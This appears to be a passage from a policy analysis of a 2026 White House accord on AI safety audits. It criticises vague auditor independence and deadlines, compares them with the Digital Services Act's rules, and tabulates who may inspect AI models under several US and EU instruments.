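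The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

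Oddly, companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors would presumably apply. Those standards are also internal, so an auditor could confirm that a company met them without asking whether they were strict enough.

The auditors may not check risk claims at all. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the auditor will "monitor model safety". The controls are meant to ensure that models don't get into digital systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could do that job thoroughly without comparing a company's published risk report with its internal evidence. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

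Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. An auditor might also have helped design the controls under review. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of the auditors' work.

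Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, and would probably gain business from such rules. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), and openly lists as one benefit that rules would keep careful auditors from being undercut. Strict accreditation could also shut out nonprofits, and METR, which works unpaid, might not count as an auditor that Anthropic had "hired".

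The criticism is still sound, because some of the evidence for it comes from people who don't sell audits. The Gujarat experiment supports it, but also suggests that Desai's remedies are incomplete, since the auditors who passed illegal readings there were already certified. Desai's proposed independent review resembles the re-checking in that experiment, but a developer would still choose and pay its auditor.

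Legislators have already defined auditor independence in the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly audit. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, audit the same platform for more than ten years running, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platforms must give auditors access to the relevant data and premises, and later publish the audit reports. The signatories of the accord could adopt similar terms without waiting for Congress. De Mooy mentions one federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would require independent audits and security testing of the most advanced systems.

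### Who may check under each instrument

Measured against the three strengths of the duty (non-obstruction, admitting assessors and open access), several of the instruments fall short of even the weakest.

| Instrument | Strength of the duty | Regulator | Hired auditor | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None of the three; developers must publish and not mislead | Receives summaries and can sue | Only if the developer chooses | No right |
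| RAISE, from January 2027 | None of the three; much the same as SB 53 | Receives summaries, can sue and may add reporting rules | Only if the developer chooses | No right |
| EU AI Act | Admitting assessors | Can examine models and demand documents | Not required by the Act itself | Only as an expert appointed by the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Admitting assessors, and not obstructing those admitted | Receives the full risk documentation | Yes, with exceptions | If the developer accepts the application |
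| Digital Services Act (platforms only) | Admitting assessors, with wider access to public data | Can demand data | Yes, every year | Yes, after a regulator vets the request |
| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | Admitting government assessors only | Up to 30 days' access before release | No provision | No provision |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Admitting assessors, on undefined terms | No stated right of access | Yes, hired by December 31, 2026 | No stated right |
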